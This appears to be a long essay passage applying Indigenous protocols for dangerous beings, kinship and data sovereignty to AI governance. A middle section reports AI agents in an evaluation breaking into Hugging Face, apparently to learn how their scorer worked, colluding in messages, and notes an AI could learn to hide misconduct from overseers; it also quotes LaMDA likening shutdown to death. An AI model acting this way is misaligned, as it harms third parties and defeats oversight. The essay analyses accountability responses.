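Requiring engineers to consult a kaitiaki protects a community's data but doesn't tell anyone how to behave around an AI system that might itself do harm. Pechawis feared powerful AIs working for governments and corporations, and proposed responding with hospitality. Many Indigenous traditions also have protocols for beings that people cannot safely treat as guests. The glaciers of the Yukon and Alaska, the taniwha of Māori waterways and the wetiko of Cree and Anishinaabe law are dangerous in different ways, so the rules for each differ.

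### Crossing a glacier

Athapaskan and Tlingit elders describe glaciers as able to hear, smell and respond to what people do. In *Glaciers and Climate Change*, the anthropologist Julie Cruikshank (2001) brought together accounts dating back to the Little Ice Age, a cold period that ended around 1850.

Most of the rules concern restraint. Travellers near a glacier should not cook with grease, make noise or taunt it. People used to paddle under the ice on the Alsek River, and in 1904 a Tlingit man, Deikinaak'w, said that the glacier would come down on them if anyone spoke there. When the explorer Frederick Schwatka crossed the Klutlan Glacier in 1891, his guides told him not to fry grease and objected even to whispering. He followed the rule about grease but dismissed their fear as superstition. A century later, Yukon elders told Cruikshank that they were dismayed by the idea of hikers frying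 bacon near glaciers in the national parks. A passage from her book *Do Glaciers Listen?*, quoted in *Future Rivers of the Anthropocene*, describes elders who "go to great lengths not to disturb them".

People still crossed glaciers, which were trade routes between the coast and the interior, so the protocol covers how to do so safely. At Yakutat, a traveller could first listen to a particular cottonwood tree, because a noise inside it meant a storm was coming.

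Some mistakes can be remedied, as in a story told by Annie Ned, a Southern Tutchone elder. A hunter almost made a glacier surge, or advance suddenly, by cooking with goat grease at the head of Kusawa Lake. To stop it, another man tore up an old blanket and threw it on the fire, since the smell of old cloth repels glaciers. In other stories, people outwit giant animals that live in the ice, such as an owl with copper claws, but rarely defeat them by strength.

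A single lapse can kill people who had no part in it. Kitty Smith, who grew up near the Lowell Glacier, said that a Tlingit boy once mocked a shaman's bald head, and the shaman punished him by summoning the glacier across the Alsek River. A lake built up behind the ice, then burst out and drowned Tlingit people camped downstream. Geoscientists estimate that an ice dam 200 metres high broke there in about 1852, though they would explain the glacier's surge differently.

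The stories also cover who is responsible for the harm. In one from Glacier Bay, a girl in seclusion speaks carelessly to a glacier, which then advances on her village. In one version, her grandmother stays behind in her place so that the girl can live to have children. In another, the girl accepts responsibility and stays. Neither version blames the glacier. An inland story adds a duty to report what happened. A Tlingit trader falls into a crevasse, and his Athapaskan partner, though terrified of being blamed, travels to the coast to tell the family. When they come to recover the body, they find the man alive.

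### Karutahi and the expressway

Taniwha live in rivers, deep pools and the sea. Māori accounts describe some as guardians of a people or place and others as predators. Keane (2012) reports in *Taniwha today* that the novelist Witi Ihimaera's kaitiaki (guardian) is a taniwha named Hine Te Ariki, in the Waipāoa River.

In 2002 New Zealand's highway agency, Transit, was building an expressway through the Waikato region. Ngāti Naho, a local hapū, objected that it would cross the swamp where Karutahi, a one-eyed taniwha, lived for half of each year. Transit stopped work on a 100-metre section. According to Ainsley Thomson, who covered the talks, the hapū and the agency then agreed that builders could carry on south of a certain point in the road, but not north of it until the matter was settled.

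NZ Herald's *Taniwha road gets all clear* describes a settlement in which Transit agreed to build a steeper embankment, so that the road would take up less of the swamp, and to redirect the drainage so that the swamp would keep its water. The changes added $15,000 to $20,000 to the cost and did not affect the road's four lanes. Ngāti Naho received no payment, and its spokesman, Rima Herbert, said the change "preserves most of the site". Keane calls this a partial rerouting, although the article mentions only the changes to the embankment and drainage.

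The settlement suggests that anyone building near a taniwha should stop when the people of the place raise the danger, ask them where it lives, and leave it enough room and water. Ngāti Naho could say where Karutahi lived, but Transit had the power to build. In Northland, hapū warned that a planned prison at Ngāwhā would block the path of Takauere, a taniwha in the form of a log, and the government built the prison anyway. Neither dispute covers what a person should do on meeting a taniwha, or when anyone may use force against one.

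Both caused controversy. Some people suspected that the objectors wanted compensation, and Māori disagreed about whether the concerns were genuine. Tahu Pōtiki, then chief executive of the Ngāi Tahu tribe's administrative body, said he did not believe in taniwha. In Christchurch Art Gallery's *What Taniwha Might Be Telling Us*, the Māori scholar Carl Mika takes their existence as given and prefers to ask how they are connected to everything else. Transit's engineers moved a drain without having to settle either question.

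### Responding to a wetiko

In Cree and Anishinaabe stories, a wetiko (or windigo) is a cannibal. Some are giants, and others are ordinary people who have become dangerous through a spiritual sickness. The legal scholar Hadley Friedland treats the wetiko as a legal category. According to a University of Alberta article on her 2018 book, *The Wetiko (Windigo) Legal Principles*, her central question is "how do we protect those we love from those we love?"

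Friedland (2012), in *Cree Legal Summary*, sets out a procedure for dealing with harm, including harm from a wetiko. Two student researchers, Kris Statnyk and Aaron Mills, studied published stories and interviewed members of the Aseniwuche Winewak Nation in Alberta. Friedland compares the result to a legal memo and expects Cree communities to dispute parts of it. It has six steps, which need not come in this order:

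- Recognise the signs. A couple who practised traditional medicine noticed that a woman smiled oddly, kept her house dark and would not get out of bed. People may also receive a warning in a dream, or notice the wind blowing backwards.
- Warn others and take precautions. When a wetiko seemed to be near an isolated family, elders from another community had the family brought to stay with them every night.
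- Ask someone with the right knowledge. One community member pointed out that not every elder is suited to every problem.
- Watch, and gather evidence. The couple observed the woman for two years. Only people strong enough to be near someone who is turning wetiko should do this.
- Confront the person, in public where possible, and deliberate. Elders ask whether the accusation is true.
- Work out who is best placed to respond, and act, if necessary before any harm occurs.

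The duty to warn is strict. In the story of Mistacayawis, a woman becomes a wetiko and kills members of her family. The others execute her younger sister for knowing of the danger and telling nobody. The elder Marie McDonald gave another reason for speaking openly: the wetiko will hear the talk and be more cautious.

The elders can direct people only when there is a threat they understand better than others do, but in a quarrel that endangers nobody they can only persuade. The whole group makes important decisions about its safety. One elder whom people often ask to decide such cases said she always discusses them first with her husband or, if he is away, with one of her sons.

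Healing was the most common and preferred response, and Friedland rejects the belief that people always killed a wetiko. Relatives might take the person to a healer in another community. In one case, before police had reached the area, a father took his daughter on horseback to be healed and kept a gun trained on her in case she attacked her two small children. Mistacayawis, however, was beyond healing, and her youngest brother killed her at her own request.

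People must keep watching someone who has been healed, since nobody recovers completely. Friedland's summary also includes compensation as a response to harm in general. In the story "Indian Laws", a man named E-pay-as leads a reckless raid to take horses from the Blackfoot, who retaliate by killing a woman and child from his community. The woman's husband demands horses from E-pay-as because his raid provoked the killings. When E-pay-as refuses, the people who enforce the rules on hunting and safety confront him, and eventually another man gives two of his own horses to settle the matter.

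Colonial authorities arrested Indigenous leaders, and executed some, for carrying out their duties under Indigenous law to protect people from wetikos. Friedland argues that the suppression of this law is an under-examined cause of later violence in Indigenous communities.

### Indigenous criticism of AI's appetite

Several Indigenous critics describe the AI industry as something that feeds on people and land. Nichole Keway Biber, a citizen of the Little Traverse Bay Bands of Odawa Indians in Michigan, argues in *Data Centers and AI Are a Betrayal of Indigenous Lifeways* that AI strengthens "predatory capitalist systems" and that the power of those who extract grows "only by diminishing everything else". Her description resembles that of a windigo, though she does not make the comparison herself. She draws on the Seven Fires Prophecies, Anishinaabe teachings in which humanity must choose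 between a path that destroys life and one that restores relationships with the earth.

Biber wants people to keep away from AI. She tells readers not to click on it, urges them to organise against data centres everywhere, and asks tribal leaders not to accept money for building them on tribal lands. Unlike the people who crossed glaciers, she does not look for a safe way to deal with the danger.

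In High Plains Reader's *The web in the sky*, an Anishinaabe columnist takes a similar position on LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The column reproduces a conversation in which LaMDA told the engineer Blake Lemoine that being turned off would be like death. The columnist's response was "pull the plug". The columnist's reason was a wish to see the stars, where the Anishinaabe came from, rather than a finding that LaMDA had harmed anyone. Under the procedure Friedland describes, people would first have looked for signs of danger and asked someone who understood them.

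The windigo appears by name in a Substack essay, *AI Empires and the Soul Sickness of Silicon Valley*, which blames current approaches to AI partly on a "Windigo soul sickness" in Western culture. The essay is weak evidence of what any nation thinks about AI. It also uses the windigo to diagnose a culture, and an engineer or a neighbour cannot act on a diagnosis alone. Friedland's six steps offer actions to take, but applying them to an AI system goes beyond what Biber or the columnist proposes, and no nation has endorsed the exercise that follows.

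### An exercise: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and took steps to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

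Applying the wetiko principles requires deciding whether the dangerous being is each agent, the model the agents run on, or the company. If it is each agent, stopping 700 programs would end the danger. But a new agent running on the same model might behave the same way, so the model is the better candidate. OpenAI's role is then roughly that of the family in the Cree accounts, as the party closest to the danger and best able to restrain it.

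Everyone would have had a duty to warn others. Any OpenAI employee who noticed the agents behaving strangely would have had to tell colleagues at once, and the company would have had to alert possible targets before it was certain of the cause. In one story in Friedland's summary, an old man dreams of approaching enemies, hides his own camp and then sends people to warn the others. Whether OpenAI failed in this duty depends on what its staff knew before 20 July. If they had noticed nothing, OpenAI's failure was that it didn't watch the agents closely enough.

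METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, so about 500 did not join the attack, though some of them may have known about it. On a strict reading of the story of the silent younger sister, those that knew would deserve condemnation too. Even without accepting her punishment, a developer could take a rule from the story and instruct every agent to alert a named person when it finds other agents planning something outside their task. This is the one part of the procedure that a running AI system could readily carry out.

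OpenAI and outside investigators would be responsible for gathering evidence and asking experts, since a family in the Cree accounts does not handle such a danger alone if it can avoid it. Confrontation is harder to apply to a model, because elders can judge a man's answer to an accusation from years of knowing him, while a model's fluent answer may not be a true account of why it acted. Investigators could more usefully question OpenAI's managers in front of the people at Hugging Face whose work the attack disrupted.

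OpenAI should have isolated the agents as soon as it saw the danger, as a safety precaution like the gun the father kept trained on his daughter. Whether to let similar agents run again affects the group's safety, so the group would decide. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Under the Cree principle, Hugging Face and others at risk would have had a say in when that training resumed. This would be the largest change from ordinary practice, in which the company that owns a model decides when to use it.

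The preference for healing suggests retraining the model before considering whether to delete it. Since nobody fully recovers from becoming a wetiko, OpenAI would have to keep watching the retrained model, however well it did on later tests. OpenAI would also owe Hugging Face compensation because it started the evaluation. E-pay-as similarly started the events that led to the deaths of the woman and child, although he did not kill them.

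A security engineer would recognise much of this, because companies already try to detect, contain and investigate attacks. The main things the Cree principles add are that staying silent is a serious wrong and that those in danger should have a part in the decision.

### Can these rules apply to something a company made?

Unlike the Lowell Glacier, an AI system was built by people, who can redesign it or stop running it. Paik-Mander, writing for the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival, describes ChatGPT as a "very sophisticated classification process" and denies that it is intelligent. If that is right, people who are as cautious around AI as they would be around a glacier are accepting a hazard that its makers could remove. An airline that found a fault in its planes would have to repair them, not just advise passengers on how to behave.

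This objection is strong against the glacier rules but weaker against the rules for a wetiko. A wetiko is somebody's wife or sister, and relatives who can restrain her have a duty to do so. Making something also does not guarantee control over it, as OpenAI found in July. Keane mentions a taniwha, Takauere, that an ancestress named Kareariki is said to have created. But the Cree procedure begins when someone shows signs of danger, so it does not cover whether a company should build a dangerous system, which is the decision its makers control most fully.

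The protocols also rest on long experience. Families who lived beside glaciers saw them surge more than once, and Cruikshank suggests that the stories may have lasted because the danger persisted. The couple who watched the sick woman could compare her with healthy people they had known all their lives. By contrast, developers replace AI models within months, so the warning signs for one may not apply to the next. Some of the rules could backfire if applied to AI. McDonald expected a wetiko that overheard people talking to become more careful, but an AI system that learned how its overseers watch for misconduct might become better at hiding it. METR judged that the July agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

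A defender of this view can separate the signs of a wetiko, which are specific, from the procedure for responding to one. Warning others, asking people who know more and continuing to watch make sense even when the danger is unfamiliar. Robert Wanyandie, a member of the Aseniwuche Winewak Nation, described similar steps for an ordinary danger, a runaway from the local jail. People looked for signs of him, such as missing belongings, and Wanyandie said the group would probably decide what to do. Friedland herself applies the wetiko principles to the present-day abuse of children. Both examples concern human beings, so they only partly support extending the approach to software.

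A developer would also need permission to adopt the procedure. The knowledge in Friedland's summary remains the intellectual property of the community and its members. The summary's terms allow only non-commercial use, so a company could not copy the six steps into the instructions of a product it sells without permission.

Describing an AI system as a monster might also excuse the people behind it. If journalists and judges think of a harmful system as a wetiko, a company could present itself as another of its victims. Biber avoids this risk by criticising the companies and the economy they serve. In *The Wetiko Legal Principles*, a review of Friedland's book, Novac (2021) identifies the book's question as whether people can reject a monstrous act without rejecting the person as a monster. That question concerns mercy towards someone a community hopes to heal, and a company could misuse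 it to ask for undeserved leniency.

These stories offer little support for a company's claim that harm from its AI system was nobody's fault, especially if it had ignored warnings. The Glacier Bay girl or her grandmother answers for the careless words, and E-pay-as faces a demand for horses after other men do the killing. The husband of the woman in the dark house denies for a long time that anything is wrong and refuses the couple's help. When he finally asks for it, they are able to heal her.

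## The view that AI has no place in kinship

People who tell stories of glaciers, taniwha and wetikos still have protocols for living with them, however dangerous they are. Other Indigenous people, including most of the guests at Archer Pechawis's dinner, refuse AI any place among their relations. Some object to the data, land and water that companies take to build it. Others object because AI has no ancestors or spirit, because it cannot owe anyone anything, or because calling it family helps the companies that own it. Each objection can hold without the others. For example, a company that ran its chatbot on solar power and paid everyone fairly would address much of the complaint about extraction, but the chatbot would still have no ancestors.

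### Ancestry and spirit

Te Rangihaeata Hare is the principal of Te Wharekura o Ruatoki, a Māori-language school in the territory of the Tūhoe iwi. He told Te Ao Māori News, in Māori, that people can never give a computer a *wairua*, or spirit, because they know it is a computer. He said a teacher has a wairua, and he does not think AI can ever replace the bond between teacher and pupil. He added that AI is not Tūhoe, Ngāti Awa or Ngāti Porou, and that Tūhoe should be left to teach Tūhoe.

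The remark about Tūhoe would stand even if a machine were found to have a spirit. *Whakapapa*, or genealogy, connects people to their ancestors, their land and each other, and a chatbot has no place in a Tūhoe genealogy even if it can recite one.

Joel Maxwell, a journalist quoted in Design Assembly's *Whose artificial intelligence?*, noticed the same lack when ChatGPT reassured him in Māori. He called it "a stranger with no face, no consciousness, no whakapapa, no body". ChatGPT also told him that it was sitting at its office desk. Developers can train a model not to make false claims of this kind, but training cannot give it a family.

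Other Māori writers do give AI a whakapapa, or genealogy. In *Weaving Potentialities and AI*, Citizen, Herangi and Tawhiao (2024) discuss whether it also has mauri, or life force. Toni Herangi compares AI to a *mere*, a short weapon usually carved from stone. The stone already has a mauri, which changes when people carve the stone and name it after an ancestor. Hollie Tawhiao agrees that AI has both mauri and whakapapa, but says its whakapapa is different from a river's. Herangi points out that people gave birth to AI, not the other way round.

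Taken literally, that would make AI a descendant, and descendants are kin. Tawhiao does not go so far. She thinks personhood for AI is possible on existing precedents but doubts that the comparison with a river works, and she wants Māori to decide once they understand the technology better. She also points out that tikanga changes, giving the example that before Covid nobody would have been allowed to attend a funeral by conference call. On her account, the lack of a suitable genealogy is a reason for caution now, and Māori could later reach a different view. Hare's objection leaves less room for such a change, but he spoke of wairua and she of mauri, so they do not directly contradict each other.

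### A person, a puppet, a shadow

Karaitiana Taiuru named one of his frameworks *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, which means "a person, a puppet, a shadow". According to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), the framework helps Māori communities judge whether an AI system fits with tikanga and respects their authority over data. Communities examine how the system collects, stores and uses information, and whether Māori keep control of knowledge that came from them. The article, which Waatea News generated with AI, does not define the three terms.

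The ordinary meanings of "person", "puppet" and "shadow" suggest one way to use the terms. Suppose a company offers an iwi health service a chatbot that talks like a kindly aunt. Under "person", the service would ask which human being is responsible for the advice. Under "puppet", it would ask which company can change what the chatbot says, because a karetao is a carved figure whose arms a performer moves with a string. Under "shadow", it would ask whose voices and knowledge the chatbot copies, and whether those people agreed.

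This is an interpretation of the title. Taiuru may use the words differently, and he may not mean to rule out kinship at all. But if a chatbot is like a puppet or a shadow, people have good reason to direct their questions and complaints to somebody behind it.

### The AI Elder

Bronwyn Carlson and Tamika Worrell of Macquarie University in Sydney asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about a similar figure. *Relational futures* combined an online survey of 36 people with yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants. The researchers showed people a picture of an older Indigenous man wearing high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example in reconnecting someone to their culture. They also asked people to imagine AI built around care and responsibility to community instead of speed.

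In *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) report that participants responded bluntly to the idea of an AI Elder. Participants asked whom it would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have a real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell conclude that AI "can't carry obligation", because communities trust Elders for their relationships and their accountability over time as well as their knowledge.

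If a human Elder wrongly tells a young man which family he comes from, his relatives can confront her, and she can apologise and help find the right family. If she keeps making such mistakes, people will stop asking her. A chatbot can also apologise, but it loses nothing by apologising, and somebody else has to put things right.

A newborn baby cannot repay anyone either, yet families call it a relative without waiting for repayment. Babies usually take on duties as they grow up, but some relatives never can, and they are still kin. The inability to owe anything is therefore a much better reason to refuse AI the position of Elder, which consists largely of duties, than to refuse it any relationship.

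The findings are preliminary, and at most 58 people cannot represent all Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander opinion. Carlson and Worrell do not say how many rejected the AI Elder. The costumed figure was also meant to provoke, and people might have reacted differently to a plain program for finding family records. But the participants' distrust had a basis in experience, because Robodebt, an automated government scheme, had wrongly demanded money from Australian welfare recipients.

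### Who gains when a product becomes family

longform.social, summarising the same research, lists "false relationality" among participants' concerns. A product that seems to be in a relationship can win trust that nobody has earned. People tell an aunt things they would not type into a form, and they may feel disloyal if they complain about her. If the aunt is a chatbot, her owner receives both the confidences and the protection from criticism.

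If an AI were kin, its owner would also speak for it. For example, if a nation wanted to stop using a company's AI language tutor, the company could reply that deleting the tutor would harm a member of the family. The nation would then have to answer a claim of kinship made by its own supplier.

Kim TallBear, a citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, a Dakota nation, works on how people make kin and on the politics of genetic science (For The Wild, *Dr. Kim TallBear on Reviving Kinship and Sexual Abundance*). She has long argued that a DNA test cannot by itself make someone Native American, because belonging also depends on whether a people claims that person. She made this argument about human beings, but it counts equally against a company that declares its own AI product to be kin.

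Businesses already borrow the language of kinship. In slides for a July 2025 seminar, Taiuru counted 15 Māori words that cybersquatters had registered as web addresses ending in ".ai", including *iwi* and *hapū*, the words for kin groups. In another case, the people who held a name chose to share it. Taiuru quotes a statement that Ngāti Whātua o Kaipara gave a data centre the name Mātai, after an ancestral site.

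This objection is about who claims that an AI is kin. It holds against a marketing department that makes the claim, but it gives Keith Goulet no reason to stop considering whether to call an AI *nisîmis* in his own circle.

### Land, water and electricity

Amber Craig compares today's data-gathering with the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands where other people already lived. In Aotearoa, officials surveyed and mapped Māori land before taking it. Craig told Te Ao Māori News that companies now take data in the same way and will sell it back to Māori, promising to tell them about their own genealogy.

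AI also needs land in the literal sense. In July 2026, Indigenous delegates discussed data centres at a meeting of the United Nations Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Grist's coverage of the meeting cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that a conventional data centre may draw 10 to 25 megawatts. A very large one built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more and uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households.

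Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 800 billion, about twelve times as much. A developer's promise of efficient cooling therefore addresses only the smaller part of this water use. These figures include data centres that store email and films, so they overstate AI's water use.

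Indigenous leaders and experts called on developers to obtain free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a community agrees without coercion, in advance and with full information. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said data centres already put great pressure on Sámi territory. Rochelle Diver, of the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe, sought wider support for Indigenous-led moratoriums. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have each passed one.

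A moratorium only works where a community has the power to enforce it. In 2025 the Anacé people of Brazil asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion data centre for TikTok on their land, saying that nobody had respected their right to consultation. Grist reports no progress on the case. Their leader, Roberto Anacé, said the project was damaging existing family ties, "separating relatives, causing fights", as well as destroying water, climate and air.

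Protesters in Santiago had more success. In 2024 a Chilean environmental tribunal suspended construction of a Google data centre, ruling that its environmental impact had not been properly considered.

Other nations want data centres. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta owns 51% of a planned 650-megawatt data centre, which will draw on an idle power plant. Majority ownership gives the nation income and a decisive vote, but it doesn't change the plant's effect on the air.

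A community can agree to a data centre, so extraction is a better reason to refuse a particular project than to deny that AI could ever be kin. Someone who rejects AI as kin can also accept Suzanne Kite's point about the stones inside a computer and hold that people owe duties to the stones, the river and the people beside it, but not to the chatbot.

### Using a tool within limits

People can refuse AI a place in the family and still use it. Hare acknowledges that AI has benefits and weaknesses. Ripeka Lessels, president of the teachers' union NZEI Te Riu Roa, told Te Ao Māori News that teachers should judge when its use is appropriate and should have a central part in writing the national guidelines. Her union sees some value in AI as a learning tool.

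Taiuru's 2025 slides include rules for generative AI that an organisation could adopt directly:

- Never give it tapu material. This covers photographs of the dead, of marae and of carvings, as well as genealogies and anything else that its kaitiaki consider tapu.
- Get permission from the knowledge-holder or author before training a model on Māori knowledge.
- Do not prompt a model to produce Māori knowledge.
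- Have an approved member of staff confirm any translation into or out of Māori.
- Record which tool you used, how you used it, the prompts and the date.

The first rule is stricter than Taiuru's 2026 specification, which keeps only rāhui data out of AI altogether, according to Te Ao Māori News. But the specification covers AI systems in general, and a generative model may require more caution because it can repeat or imitate what it has learned.

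The Australian paper *Relational futures* recommends a different kind of limit. It calls for clear restrictions on AI in care and other settings that depend on relationships, with humans remaining accountable. An aged-care home might let software draft its rosters but not let a chatbot replace a visitor. One participant feared being left behind and wanted Indigenous people involved in how AI is designed, trained and used.

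Te Manawahoukura's *When Artificial Intelligence meets Ancestral Intelligence* proposes small data centres that serve iwi. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, accept that the risks are real but challenge the assumption that an ancient culture must be static. Francis Woolagoodja is a Dambimangari Traditional Owner from the Kimberley, in Western Australia.

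Almost all of this guidance is for people. A developer could still infer a rule for a chatbot from the reaction to the AI Elder. If the young man looking for his family asks the chatbot to be his grandmother, it should decline and help him search public records and write to people who may have known her.

### Does refusing kinship permit exploitation?

Lewis and colleagues answer the argument from ancestry by saying that Indigenous communities already talk with non-human kin across "differences in material, vibrancy, and genealogy", so a machine's lack of human ancestors need not exclude it from kinship. Their larger reply draws on their historical argument about enslavement. They argue that anyone who insists that AI is only a tool keeps alive the category that colonisers once used against Indigenous people.

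The reply is strong against a company that calls AI "only a tool" and asks no further questions. It is weaker against Hare, or against Carlson and Worrell, who reject AI as a relation but still restrict what people may do with it because of duties to pupils, communities and Country. Calling something a relative is also poor protection by itself, since people exploit their relatives too. Kite could fairly respond that people who see AI as a mere object soon forget the mine its materials came from, and that those who reject kinship with AI have to keep remembering the mine without the help of a kinship framework.

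Both sides could oppose the Anacé data centre and ask for the same consent. They would disagree about a case that affects no other person, such as a man who, while alone, abuses a chatbot that keeps no record of it. Kite would say he has behaved badly towards the chatbot. Someone who denies that AI can be kin might worry about how the abuse affected him, but would not think he had wronged the chatbot.

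## Does protocol bind the AI system or the people who make and run it?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a chant that only women may hear in the community it comes from, and the chatbot recites it. The community could blame the man, the archive that let the recording out, the company that trained the chatbot, the government that permits such training, or the chatbot itself, and the frameworks contain instructions for all five.

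| Addressee | Instruction | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design the system with a specific community | Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group |
| Developer | Give something back for the materials, from the mine onwards | Kite |
| Developer | Keep rāhui data out of AI systems | Taiuru |
| Data steward | Handle each request for recordings according to tikanga | Te Hiku Media |
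| Data steward | Keep the record of consent with each part of a merged dataset | Kukutai and colleagues |
| State | Publish a register of the algorithms agencies use | Te Kāhui Raraunga |
| User | Do not give a generative model tapu material | Taiuru |
| User | Do not use the speech tools for surveillance | Te Hiku Media |
| Running system | Leave if a player tries to force the lesson to start | Brown |
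| Running system | Help at ceremonies without drawing attention | Anishinaabe participants on Oʻahu |
| Running system | Preserve abundance for future generations | Lewis |

Most of the instructions to people come from documents that an organisation can adopt or sign now, and Te Hiku can cut off a user who breaks its agreement. The three instructions for a running system come from a design for a virtual-reality lesson, a proposed role for AI and a sequence of poems. A developer would also have to build each of these into the system before it could follow them.

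A framework's wording can obscure whom it binds. The Working Group's third guideline states that AI systems should be "responsible to those communities" they serve, which grammatically places the duty on the system. But a salmon forecasting system cannot answer to a community for a bad year, and the group wrote its guidelines for people and institutions. In the introduction, the group tells developers that they may think they are making a product but are really building a relationship, which they should look after.

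A list of rights can omit who must uphold them. *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) sets out twelve rights that the Global Indigenous Data Alliance identified in 2023, including a right to refuse certain uses of data. A nation that refuses a use still needs to know who must act on its refusal, whether that is the archive, a company that has already copied the archive, or an assistant now answering questions about it.

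West also describes an audit by Sterling and colleagues, who turned the Māori Data Governance Model into 24 criteria and applied them to New Zealand's Covid tracing app. The app met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. Although the audit assessed the app, only the officials in charge of it could correct the failings.

### Acting properly and answering for failure

The argument that protocol should bind only people is about accountability, which was also why Carlson and Worrell doubted the idea of an AI Elder. If a community accepted that protocol bound the AI system, the company running it could say that the system had broken protocol and that nobody at the company had.

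One argument for binding the system is that people see little of what it does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sent each other tens of thousands of messages, far more than OpenAI's staff could have approved one by one. Nobody at a chatbot company reads the request for the women's chant before the chatbot answers it. If the chatbot is to withhold the chant, some instruction has to govern its reply. The Working Group noted in 2020 that AI was gaining "behavioural autonomy", and it wanted each community's values built into the protocols that control how such technology runs.

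These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one party can be responsible for following a rule and another for answering when it is broken. A dog trained not to chase sheep has to hold back even while the farmer is asleep, but if it kills a neighbour's lamb, the farmer pays. Similarly, a chatbot could be bound by a rule against reciting the chant, and its developer could still be answerable if it broke that rule.

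When a chatbot withholds a chant that protocol restricts, someone who regards the chatbot as kin may say that it has shown respect, while someone who doesn't will say that its developer has.

### An archive that checks who is asking

Mukurtu, a free platform for community archives, already enforces some protocols in software. *A Community of Relations* (Christen, Merrill and Wynne, 2017) traces it to 2002, when Kimberly Christen visited the National Archives in Darwin with members of the Warumungu Aboriginal community of Central Australia. They found images of dead people displayed online without a warning, and pictures of sacred places with no connection to the ancestors who care for them. Former missionaries, schoolteachers and researchers had also given the community thousands of photographs, which anyone could now copy without asking. When community members looked through the photographs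 on Christen's laptop, they knew without discussion which families should see each one.

Commercial archive software had no place for that knowledge, so they designed their own and launched it in 2007. Whoever uploaded a picture had to state which families could see it and whether it was restricted to men, to women, or to people related to certain countries. The uploader also had to state whether it was sacred, and therefore for elders only, and whether it showed anyone who had died. Each user made a profile with their gender, kin group, parents' families and parents' country, and had the status of community member, traditional owner or elder. The software showed people only the items that matched their profiles, so a man's search would leave out women's ritual material.

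These checks work at any hour and on people who don't know the protocol. They depend on people registering honestly, although in a small community somebody would probably notice if a man had registered as a woman.

The software also covers only part of the protocol behind its name. Michael Jampin Jones, a Warumungu elder, named it after the *mukurtu*, a dilly bag in which elders kept sacred things. The elders had to protect the contents but could not be "stingy", and had to open the bag when younger people asked respectfully. The software can restrict access, but an elder has to judge whether someone has asked respectfully.

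Other communities wanted different rules. The Squamish Nation in Canada needed an archive that could follow its clans and families, and Maasai in Kenya wanted to separate material for sale from material for their own use. Christen and colleagues therefore turned the custom project into a general one, which more than 600 Indigenous groups now use, according to Restitution Matters' *Museums, AI consultants and visitors…*.

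Under Mukurtu's current rules, described in *Understanding Communities and Cultural Protocols*, each community creates its own protocols, and stewards decide who belongs to each one. Everyone can see items under an open protocol, but only logged-in members of a strict protocol can see its items. A community can also combine protocols. In an example from the Sustainable Heritage Network, only female elders can see an item marked both "Women Only" and "Elders Only". The Wonnarua Nation Aboriginal Corporation's *Cultural protocols* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the public can see open material and a closed protocol might cover one family.

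This flexibility has moved much of the knowledge from the program back to the stewards. Whatever a community calls its protocols, "functionally they are all the same", because the program checks whether a person is a member. For stories told only in winter, a steward would apparently need to open the protocol when winter begins and close it when winter ends. Michelle Lee Brown's Eel Elder, by contrast, would follow the moon by itself.

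The platform can also restrain institutions. Washington State University built a version with six tribes of the Columbia Plateau. Its entry for a slide of the bakery at the Chemawa Indian School, in Oregon, includes a recording of Percy Brigham, a Umatilla elder, who describes eating mush with worms in it for breakfast because otherwise he would have gone hungry. University and museum staff cannot alter this recording or anything else a tribe has recorded about a photograph.

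Mukurtu retrieves items but does not compose answers. Suppose an archive added an AI assistant that could read the whole collection. The assistant might describe a women's ceremony to a man who could not open the photographs of it. It would be safer to let the assistant read only what the person asking is allowed to see. The stewards' decisions would still control access, and the assistant would not need to understand the ceremony. This precaution would fail if a developer had trained the model on the whole collection, because the model could repeat what it had learned without checking anyone's membership.

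### Labels and records of origin

Most Indigenous recordings and photographs are outside such archives, and the communities they came from often don't legally own them. Christen and colleagues designed Traditional Knowledge Labels for this material. One label marks an item as sacred, another as limited to certain seasons, and a third names the community it came from. Mukurtu's *Our Mission* describes the labels as a way to add information about access and use to works in the public domain or owned by someone else. Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson of New York University co-founded, provides labels to communities, institutions and researchers worldwide.

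A label gives viewers guidance but does not restrict what they can do. For example, a visitor can still download a photograph labelled as sacred. A program can follow a label only if someone has stored it in a machine-readable form and someone else has written code to act on it. If the label appears only as a picture on a web page, a program that collects images may save the photograph without the label.

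The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2025) addressed part of this problem on 14 November 2025, when it published a recommended practice for recording the origin and history (provenance) of Indigenous Peoples' data. It had authorised the project more than five years earlier. According to the abstract, the practice includes "digitally embedding" this record so that people can identify the data later. For the women's chant, the record might name the singer's nation and the collector and list later copies. If the 1,381 hours of Māori audio used to train Whisper had carried such records, and OpenAI had published them, Te Hiku could have checked whether its recordings were included.

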